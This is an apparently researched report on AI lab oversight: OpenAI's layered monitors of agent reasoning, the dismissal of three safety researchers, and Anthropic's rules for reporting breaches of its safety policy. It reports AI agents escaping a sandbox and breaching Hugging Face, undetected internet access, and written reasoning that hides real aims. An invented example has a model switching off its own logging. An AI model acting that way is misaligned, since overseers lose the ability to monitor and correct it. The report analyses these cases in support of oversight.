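Much of the escalation path is now software. In October, OpenAI described a layered system, which Business Today summarised. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other AI models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the full record and decide whether to alert a person. This spares people from reading an impossible amount of text, but they hear of a problem only if the software passes it on. Forlini notes research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that a model's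 written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company trains its models to try to reduce that risk.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, it alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was a favourable test because OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail and used what it learned to make its monitors better at catching that kind of behaviour. It also did not test how people would respond to an alert. In June, an alert reached the right people two weeks before the attack, and they let the test continue.

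The model that got onto the internet on 20 September is better evidence, because nobody knew in advance what it would do. According to OpenAI, its monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped the run. In May, by contrast, the work continued for weeks after a team saw agents on the internet.

All these figures are OpenAI's own, and they describe an alert that worked. The Times reported that when OpenAI reviewed its records after the September incident, it found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected. If those happened under the new monitoring, the 15-minute figure covers only the escapes the system detects, and the number it misses is more important. OpenAI could also publish how many alerts its responders receive and how many are false, since responders who clear many false alarms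 are likely to check later alerts less carefully.

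## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had argued with senior colleagues under their own names, whereas the employees who had warned executives about monitoring stayed anonymous. OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers deny leaking anything and believe the company punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. Neither side has published the documents that could settle the dispute.

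### What the three had argued for

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a week later, describes their jobs. Korbak investigated why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and he was METR's technical contact when it analysed the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni, a founding member of the testing organisation Apollo Research, took part in the same investigation and worked on alignment evaluations. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. A petition that popularised the term gathered 394 signatures from OpenAI employees.

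The three say they had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that could be more capable but harder to monitor. A monitor can only read reasoning that a model writes down. If an agent writes in its notes that it plans to log in with a stolen password, a monitor can alert somebody before the login. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might leave no such note, and the monitor would see only the login.

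*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what they did about it. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking AI companies not to build such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

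Meanwhile, Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from OpenAI's intellectual property, and Korbak objected that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. Both disputes were about information that the company had reasons to guard.

### The leak investigation

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak.

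OpenAI's security team questioned the three researchers and some other employees, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set these chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

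Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Korbak had a legitimate reason to talk to him, because METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says the two of them talked on OpenAI's Slack as well as Signal.

Deleted messages are poor evidence for either side. Korbak calls the setting that deletes messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and it limits what a thief can read on a stolen phone. But it also removes the conversations that investigators looking for a leak want to read, and that could have cleared an innocent researcher.

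### The two accounts

The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing which information they had mishandled. The account of what OpenAI told them therefore comes mostly from their own statements, including the posts on X reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
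|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, and with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the sole reason for the dismissals |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed | The same comment about Signal |
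| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

OpenAI has firmly defended the dismissals but given few specifics. On 9 October its research leaders published a note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The company also told NPR, in a statement that appears in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had violated policies more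 than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group.

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal and often considerate. As a result, however, the company has made a serious accusation in public without the details anyone would need to answer it. For example, the three researchers complain of rumours inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo, and say nobody ever raised this with them.

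### What outsiders cannot decide

It isn't publicly known whether any of the three gave secrets to anyone. OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which could mean anything from giving a rival a design to using an unapproved app.

OpenAI and the researchers also disagree about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". A dated copy of the policy and any written permission from Balesni's managers would do much to settle this.

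The motive for the dismissals is harder to establish. Some facts count against retaliation. OpenAI had put Korbak on the METR work, its chief scientist shares the worry about monitorability, and nobody has reported mass dismissals among the 394 employees who signed the petition. But the three had recently pressed senior colleagues on sensitive subjects, and the reason Wang reports has no obvious connection to Greenblatt or the leak.

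Both explanations could be partly right. A company may find that a researcher whom managers already consider a nuisance really did break a rule, and dismiss him when a colleague would only have received a warning. The most useful evidence would therefore be how OpenAI treated the other employees it questioned, and whether any of them had also used disappearing messages.

### An appeal to the oversight bodies

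The three addressed their letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, on the grounds that these bodies hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI. They did not ask for their jobs back. They made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.
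2. As long as safety depends on monitoring models, OpenAI and its competitors should not go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor.
3. OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that employees may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and should set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

This was a sensible approach given the researchers' weak position. The SSC can halt a release, but none of its publicly known powers cover dismissals, so it could easily have set aside a plea for reinstatement as outside its remit. Whether OpenAI can still monitor its models is clearly within the remit of both the SSC and the SAG. But the researchers could no longer attend meetings, look up test results or check whether anybody had acted on their advice. They could add pressure only through publicity, and they posted the letter on X on 8 October.

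Managers responded quickly to the recommendations. The day before the posts, an unnamed research leader wrote to staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with them, according to KJZZ. The public note of 9 October covered them in more detail.

The research leaders promised to announce contracts with evaluators within weeks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November, but all three researchers saw the restricted access as a retreat from Altman's promise.

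The research leaders agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". That is weaker than what the researchers had asked for, since a company can sincerely want everyone to commit and still build a less monitorable model because one competitor has refused.

On openness, the leaders wrote that critical debates happen at OpenAI every day and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside groups. They did not promise rules for such work, the letter's most specific request and probably the easiest to grant.

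These replies came from research leaders, but the researchers had written to three bodies that are supposed to check management. None of the three appears to have replied publicly. If the SSC looked into the matter privately, the remaining safety staff would have no way of knowing whether an appeal to it had achieved anything.

### The questions from Congress

The twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman on 29 October asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

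The deadline for a reply was 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by the end of the month, though it may have replied privately. Rep. Greg Casar, who led the letter, had corresponded with the company before. His office published a response in which he called OpenAI's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning".

The Democrats also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI could reasonably want to narrow that promise, since an employee who sent a competitor the design of a new model might call it safety information. The questions about the three researchers are easier to defend, because OpenAI could answer most of them confidentially.

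A letter from members of the minority party has little force. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that Democrats will control both chambers and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the investigators' findings and the policy as it stood in September.

### Aschenbrenner, the exit agreements and the "right to warn"

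Wang wrote on X that the three were not the first to leave OpenAI "under suspicious circumstances". The best-known earlier case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent some directors a memo about the company's poor security. In April 2024, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relayed a report that OpenAI had dismissed him and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on the Superalignment team.

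*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises Aschenbrenner's claims that OpenAI reprimanded him for taking the memo to the board, searched for a reason to dismiss him, and told him explicitly that he would have kept his job without the memo. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI told the New York Times that year that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

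If Aschenbrenner's account is right, his case is worse than the one in 2026, because directors are at the top of the escalation path and warning them is not leaking. The cases are otherwise similar, as both involved a leak investigation, contact with outside researchers, and a dispute over whether the company's norms allowed that contact. Two disputed cases don't prove a pattern of retaliation. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so even a fair leak investigation would often lead to them.

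OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the vested equity of departing staff who criticised the company and forbade them to mention the agreement, Vox reported in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that spring, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After the publicity, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce these terms. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that July, whistleblowers said they had filed a complaint about the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements, which they considered illegally restrictive. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Charles Grassley took up the matter.

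In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter's claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories asked companies to end agreements that bar criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

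Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for giving few details of the recklessness they alleged. The criticism was fair, but the signatories could reply that they were protesting against confidentiality agreements. The researchers dismissed in 2026 have a similar problem, because they cannot describe the model designs that worried them without revealing the information OpenAI accuses them of mishandling.

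### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI now has a published Raising Concerns Policy. It supplied a link to the policy in the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic answered in the same survey that it had a policy but had not made it public.

Under OpenAI's policy, employees can raise issues through the company's ordinary internal channels or anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024 and runs 24 hours a day. The policy also recognises their right to report to government agencies, and OpenAI names four: the National Labor Relations Board, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. The policy prohibits harassing or retaliating against people who raise issues, including those about AI safety.

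In a January 2026 version of the policy, OpenAI promises to protect employees who raise concerns "in good faith" and expects them to do so thoughtfully, constructively and in good time, through the listed channels. It also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable, because a company could hardly function if everyone who lost an argument filed a complaint. But a safety researcher's concern is often a disagreement about a decision, and the executives who reportedly rejected the warnings about monitoring may well have believed their own reasoning was sound.

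The policy would clearly cover Korbak's internal objection that METR was getting too little access. It is much less likely to cover his Signal messages to Greenblatt, who worked for neither OpenAI nor a government agency. A manager who resented the objection could therefore cite the messages instead. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI did this, but the policy would do little to prevent it.

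Employees may also struggle to enforce the policy. AIWI, an organisation that advises insiders at AI companies, points out that internal policies usually create no legal rights. Most US technology workers are employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. Statutes help in some cases. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's main whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that break no law. A newer state law on frontier AI only partly fills this gap.

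AIWI also suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. If 95% of whistleblowers go to their own company first, they would make up about 95% of the cases even if every route were equally dangerous.

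### Fear and secrecy

A chilling effect occurs when people give up permitted behaviour because they fear punishment. Its size depends partly on how well they understand why someone else was dismissed. Suppose 40 researchers regularly talk to outside experts, and five of them use disappearing messages. If the company dismisses someone and announces that disappearing messages were the reason, those five turn the feature off. If it announces only a breach of trust, all 40 may stop talking to outsiders, even if the dismissal was entirely justified.

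Korbak says the three have heard from former colleagues who say they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute and is passing on private conversations, but the claim is plausible. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals expose the dangers of self-regulation. The argument is strongest where outsiders can't see a problem, because self-regulation then depends on employees who are willing to report it.

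OpenAI nevertheless has good reasons to guard its model designs. They cost a great deal to develop, and a leak gives them to competitors for free. Critics who complained for years that OpenAI was too easy to steal from should also want it to investigate leaks. Secrecy can also help safety, because publishing a design that makes models more powerful but harder to monitor may encourage other companies to copy it. The three researchers write that the article about Astra undermined their work on limits across companies.

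Anthropic set a similar limit when it gave METR's staff access comparable to an employee's in October 2026. It told its employees to share information with them but excluded model architectures because of the high risk of leaks. The dismissed researchers also saw the danger in architecture, so companies are least willing to share the information an outside expert would most need.

### Would written rules on outside contact help?

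Petra, the invented researcher whose model switched off its own logging in 14 of 200 runs, might want an outside expert's opinion. Her company could adopt this rule: "Staff may discuss test results and model behaviour with the outside experts on this list, using the company's shared workspace. They may not discuss model architecture. A named person will answer questions about unclear cases in writing within one working day, and the company will not punish anyone for following the answer."

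Petra could then send her 14 logs to an expert the same afternoon. The company would have a record of what she sent, which she could use to defend herself. This would be better for both than an informal understanding that each remembers differently.

The rule would have helped with two of the three dismissals. If Korbak had known that Signal was forbidden, he could have used Slack, and if he had used Signal anyway, the breach would have been easy to prove. A written answer about Balesni's proposal would have shown whether OpenAI had approved the version he sent to Greenblatt. The rule would not have helped Wang, whose case concerned an inbox, or deterred whoever spoke to The Information, since that person presumably knew that doing so was forbidden.

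Clear rules can also be restrictive. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research requires outside assessors to involve the company before they have a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. An unlisted employee with an unwelcome observation therefore cannot discuss it with an assessor without OpenAI knowing about the conversation. A long rulebook would also give a hostile manager more minor breaches to cite against an employee.

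Concerns about architecture need a different route, because no company is likely to let its staff discuss unreleased designs freely with outsiders. The SSC is a natural place to take them, since its members are directors and can see the company's secrets. The committee could hire an expert under a confidentiality agreement to examine a design that a researcher considers unmonitorable. Balesni took his proposal to a board member, but he had no formal right to a review or an answer.

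The SSC could also review dismissals. OpenAI could commit to sending it the written reasons within a week of dismissing any member of a safety team, along with the evidence, the employee's reply and a list of how the company had treated similar breaches. The details would stay confidential, and the directors would tell the remaining staff only which rule the person had broken and whether the committee accepted the company's reasons.

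## Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy

Anthropic's employees can report, anonymously if they wish, that the company has broken its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). This channel is narrower than OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, but it has fixed rules on when the directors must hear of a report. By default, reports have gone to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior executive who also helps decide which models the company develops and releases. Anthropic does not appear to have published how often employees use the channel.

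### What counts as a breach

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), Anthropic promises a process for reporting "potential noncompliance with this policy". What an employee can report therefore depends on what the RSP obliges Anthropic to do. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the RSP has separated Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't promise to follow alone.

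| What Anthropic does | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| Publishes a Risk Report, its periodic assessment of its models' dangers, eight months after the last one | Yes. The limit is six months |
| Shows the unredacted report to only 150 employees | Yes. The minimum is 200 |
| Drops a safeguard that it described in a Risk Report and never mentions the change | Yes, if the change is noteworthy. It must track and report such changes |
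| Misses one of its published safety goals | No, but the next Risk Report must address the failure |
| Releases a model with weaker safeguards than it recommends for the industry | Usually not. The recommendations bind it only in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model |

Petra, the invented researcher whose model switched off its own logging, might have nothing to report under these rules, because a model's misbehavior is not in itself a breach by the company. Omitting her finding from a Risk Report could be a breach.

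Anthropic (2026) lists two more channels for other concerns in its Transparency Hub: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Petra's finding fits the forum best. But Anthropic describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous, and the RSP's rules on informing the board apply only to reports of breaches.

### From a report to the board

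AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) examined the reporting policy when Anthropic first published it, and reports that the company wrote it for employees and board members but that it also seems to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate models. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous uses NAVEX, a third-party reporting tool. NAVEX can hide a person's name, but the investigator may still guess who complained if, for example, only three people knew that a test was missing.

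Under the RSP, Anthropic must investigate a report promptly, take proportionate action if it is true, and document the findings. Every quarter it must update the directors on the reports it has received, including those it found groundless. If a report is true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

It matters a lot who decides whether a report is true and how serious it is. Suppose a researcher complains on 10 January that a Risk Report omits an alarming test, and the investigator concludes ten days later that the omission was allowed. The directors may first hear of the complaint at the end of March, when customers have been using the model for two months. The quarterly update is still useful, because the investigator can't keep the complaint from the directors entirely, and a director who sees four rejected complaints about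 the same team can ask why.

The RSP is less clear about when a concern counts as a report. An employee might mention a possible breach to her manager and assume that she has reported it, while the manager thinks the conversation was informal. If nobody records it as a report, no investigation starts and the board's quarterly update omits the possible breach.

Anthropic promises to protect anyone who reports a breach from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to make them keep such clauses secret. OpenAI's old exit agreements restricted departing staff in both ways. AIWI noted that Anthropic's policy treats internal reports of breaches as legally protected, but could not yet tell which law this was based on. The RSP is voluntary, so breaking it is not necessarily illegal.

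AIWI's figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission allow a rough comparison of the risks of reporting inside and outside a company. In 2021, 75% of the commission's successful cases came from people who had first reported internally, but 95% of the retaliation cases it documented involved such people. Suppose both figures described the same 1,000 whistleblowers, 100 of whom suffered retaliation. Then 95 of the 750 who first reported internally would have suffered it, or about 13%, compared with 5 of the other 250, or 2%.

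The two figures describe different groups, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger. We should expect some gap, because an employer can't punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about. This is also the best argument for letting people report anonymously internally.

### The two published versions

Anthropic published the first version of its reporting policy in December 2025. AIWI wrote that Anthropic was the second major AI company to publish such a policy, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. Anthropic released a revised version to its staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March (Anthropic, 2026). The company says the revision expands the reporting channels, adds a way to make informal inquiries and matches the rewritten RSP.

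The table compares AIWI's account of the first version with the rules that Anthropic has described since the rewrite.

| | December 2025 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives an ordinary report | The Responsible Scaling Officer | A choice of recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer |
| Who receives a report about the officer | Anthropic's president | At least one member of the board |
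| Questions short of a report | No separate route | Employees can ask informally about possible breaches |

The informal route is probably the most useful addition for an employee who isn't sure what the RSP requires. If she notices that a safeguard works differently from its description in the last Risk Report, she can now ask whether the difference is big enough to matter before she accuses anyone.

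The choice of recipients also helps because employees no longer have to start with the officer. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided only for anonymous reports to the officer. However, an executive who does not report to the officer may still report to the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports together with the officer.

### The officer's other jobs

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, according to AI Productivity. He succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. AIWI still named Kaplan as the officer in December 2025.

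The officer has far more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise on releases. Under the RSP, the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and makes the "ultimate determination" on a Risk Report jointly with the chief executive. The RSP has no rule for when the two disagree. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy, oversees whether safety work gets enough resources, and interprets unclear rules.

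This makes him a poor investigator of some complaints. An employee might report that Anthropic released a model on the basis of a flawed risk assessment. Kaplan would have approved that assessment, and may have decided what the rule the employee thinks the company broke means. Even if he were honest, he might find it hard to accept that he had been wrong. In the three lines model, a chief science officer also leads the builders, so Kaplan would be checking work for which he is partly responsible.

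But there is a good case for giving the job to someone senior. A co-founder has the status to challenge colleagues, which the British inquiry into banking standards found that banks' risk officers lacked. Kaplan can also understand a disputed test quickly, whereas a compliance lawyer might have to rely on the people under investigation to explain it.

Anthropic could keep these advantages by separating approval from investigation. Kaplan would continue to approve models, and an internal auditor who answers to the board would handle complaints about decisions he had approved. The closest current equivalent in the RSP is a third-party review that Anthropic commissions roughly once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore establish that the officer had investigated a complaint promptly, but would not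 judge whether the officer was right to reject it.

### A complaint about the officer

Under the first version of the policy, a report about the officer's own behaviour went directly to Anthropic's president. Anthropic gave that title to Daniela Amodei, another co-founder, in February 2026. She is the sister of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and both sit on the board.

The newer rule requires at least one recipient of such a report to be a director, but the RSP does not require that director to be from outside the company. Daniela Amodei is a director, so Anthropic could comply by continuing to send these reports to her.

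The bypass works well enough if, for example, the officer has ignored a report. It works less well if an employee thinks the officer and the chief executive were both wrong to approve a release, because she may have to complain to an executive who works with both of them and is related to one. The RSP also has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive alone. Anthropic could easily improve the policy by naming an outside director as the recipient in both situations.

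### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

In February 2026 Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, to its board. The board already included Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi and Jay Kreps, according to *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors* (Chowdhry, 2026).

One criticism of this board is that it is not independent of management, since at least two of its directors also run the company. Executives sit on the boards of many companies, but the overlap matters more here because the board is the last body inside Anthropic to receive a report that the company has broken its safety policy.

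Anthropic's main response to the pressure on directors to put shareholders' money first is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. As Anthropic explained in 2023, this pressure arises because shareholders normally have the exclusive right to elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh the public interest against profit, but that status alone gives them little reason to do so. The company therefore created Class T shares, which only the Trust holds and which let it elect and remove some of the directors.

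The Trust's share of the board grows as time passes and Anthropic raises money. In 2023 the company expected the Trust to elect a majority by 2027. In July 2026 it still said the majority would come "over time", so it is unclear whether the Trust had one by then. Later investors elect their own director.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND
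- Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the Trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the 2023 list is not a reliable record of the current trustees. This system should also reduce management's influence over the choice of trustees over time.

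A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defends this as a safeguard against mistakes in an experimental design, and says the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Its 2023 announcement didn't include the percentages, so outsiders can't judge how much shareholder support it would take to weaken the Trust.

The Trust does more to change who chooses the directors than what they know. A director elected by the Trust gets the same quarterly update on breaches as Dario Amodei, and management may have written it. The trustees may not get the update at all, because the RSP entitles them to regular briefings on matters related to Risk Reports but provides for updates on reported breaches only to the board.

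Removing a director is also a drastic response to one badly handled complaint. Anthropic does not expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions, and most reports of breaches would probably look like daily business. The trustees have a more direct role in one situation, when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends partly on comparing its risks with those from other developers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the trustees and the board must then both approve the Risk Report.

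### The lapses that Anthropic disclosed in 2024

The best public evidence of how Anthropic handles breaches is from October 2024, when the company reviewed its compliance after a year under the first RSP and listed four ways it had fallen short.

Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It also replaced the tasks in a test of how well models work on their own, although one could read its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as requiring a change to the policy first. In one subject, staff did not design the tests to show the safety margin the RSP called for, which was meant to give warning well before a larger model became dangerous.

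In the remaining lapse, potentially the most serious, some tests omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it write out its reasoning or try a task several times. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts at a task has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A company that lets it try only once could greatly underestimate what an attacker could get from it by trying repeatedly.

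Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk and that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, replaced the numerical margin with a more general requirement, and began tracking gaps in its testing techniques. According to AI Productivity, the company used the lapses to justify more flexible rules. Anthropic had a fair argument for the longer interval, since rushed tests can be worse than late ones. But it broke a rule, judged the breach harmless and then relaxed the rule, and it did not mention involving any outsider in these steps.

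Anthropic's disclosure of a three-day delay is still a good sign, because outsiders probably wouldn't have discovered it. It is weaker evidence about the reporting channel, since Anthropic attributed the findings to its own review and did not mention any report from an employee. Its public log of changes to the RSP listed no further lapses up to 26 May 2026.

### What follows from the lack of figures

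Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports it receives, how many prove true, or whether anyone later suffered for making one. AIWI says the company informally shared some information about the channel's use during a review of the RSP with METR, and AIWI has asked it to publish such information regularly. AIWI also suggests that companies track the total number of reports, how many are anonymous, and how satisfied reporters are with the process.

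The channel exists and has sensible written rules, but readers can't tell whether staff trust it or whether a report has ever changed a decision. Even a published count of zero reports would be ambiguous. Suppose one company receives no reports in a year and another receives 20, of which 18 are anonymous and 5 prove true. The first may have had no breaches, or its staff may not know that the channel exists, which AIWI says is common. Staff at the second are reporting real problems, but the high share of anonymous reports suggests that they are afraid.

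Anthropic could reasonably worry that publishing a small number of cases would identify the people involved. Publishing only yearly totals would mostly avoid this, and the company already has to compile something similar for its directors every quarter.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). He had moved from OpenAI four months earlier and left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

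Coxon is not known to have used Anthropic's internal channels first. He did not mention them in his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduced in Turkish, or in the interview Axios published. He may have raised his worries with colleagues privately.

He also had no obvious breach to report. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make companies "skip steps in the oversight process". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he found the company's safety work sincere. He had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

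The Responsible Scaling Officer could not have resolved that objection by investigating it, because Anthropic could comply fully with the RSP and still be in the race that Coxon wanted to stop. In his posts, he objected to private companies taking such a gamble at all, so even a sympathetic reply from inside one of them would not have addressed his concern.

Management would also have learned nothing new about the danger from a report. The day after the resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

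## Anthropic's published safety goals and Risk Reports

Anthropic's employees can report the company only for breaking its own promises, which it rewrote in February 2026. In the new Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with dates, alongside its Risk Reports. By November it had declared four of its original goals complete, retired another that it had only partly met, and published two Risk Reports. In the second, it disclosed a serious gap in its safeguards that it had not noticed when it wrote the first.

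### What the two documents must contain

The Roadmap covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest known version, took effect on 8 July. It describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments" but public goals on which the company will grade itself. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full Roadmap, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic may change any goal, though it promises to try not to weaken one simply because the company can't achieve it. It hopes that public deadlines will make departments cooperate on work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

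Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every model the public can use, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Anthropic must describe how these models could cause a catastrophe, its test results, its protections, the remaining risk, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

| Step | Who does it | What the public must get |
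|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Anthropic's own subject experts | The report, with redactions |
| Feedback | Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders | Nothing |
| Approval | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The decision and the reasons for it |
| Notification | The board and the Trust receive the report, the decision and the internal feedback | Nothing |
| External review | An outside organisation, in some cases | A written review, unless the Trust asks for a private one |

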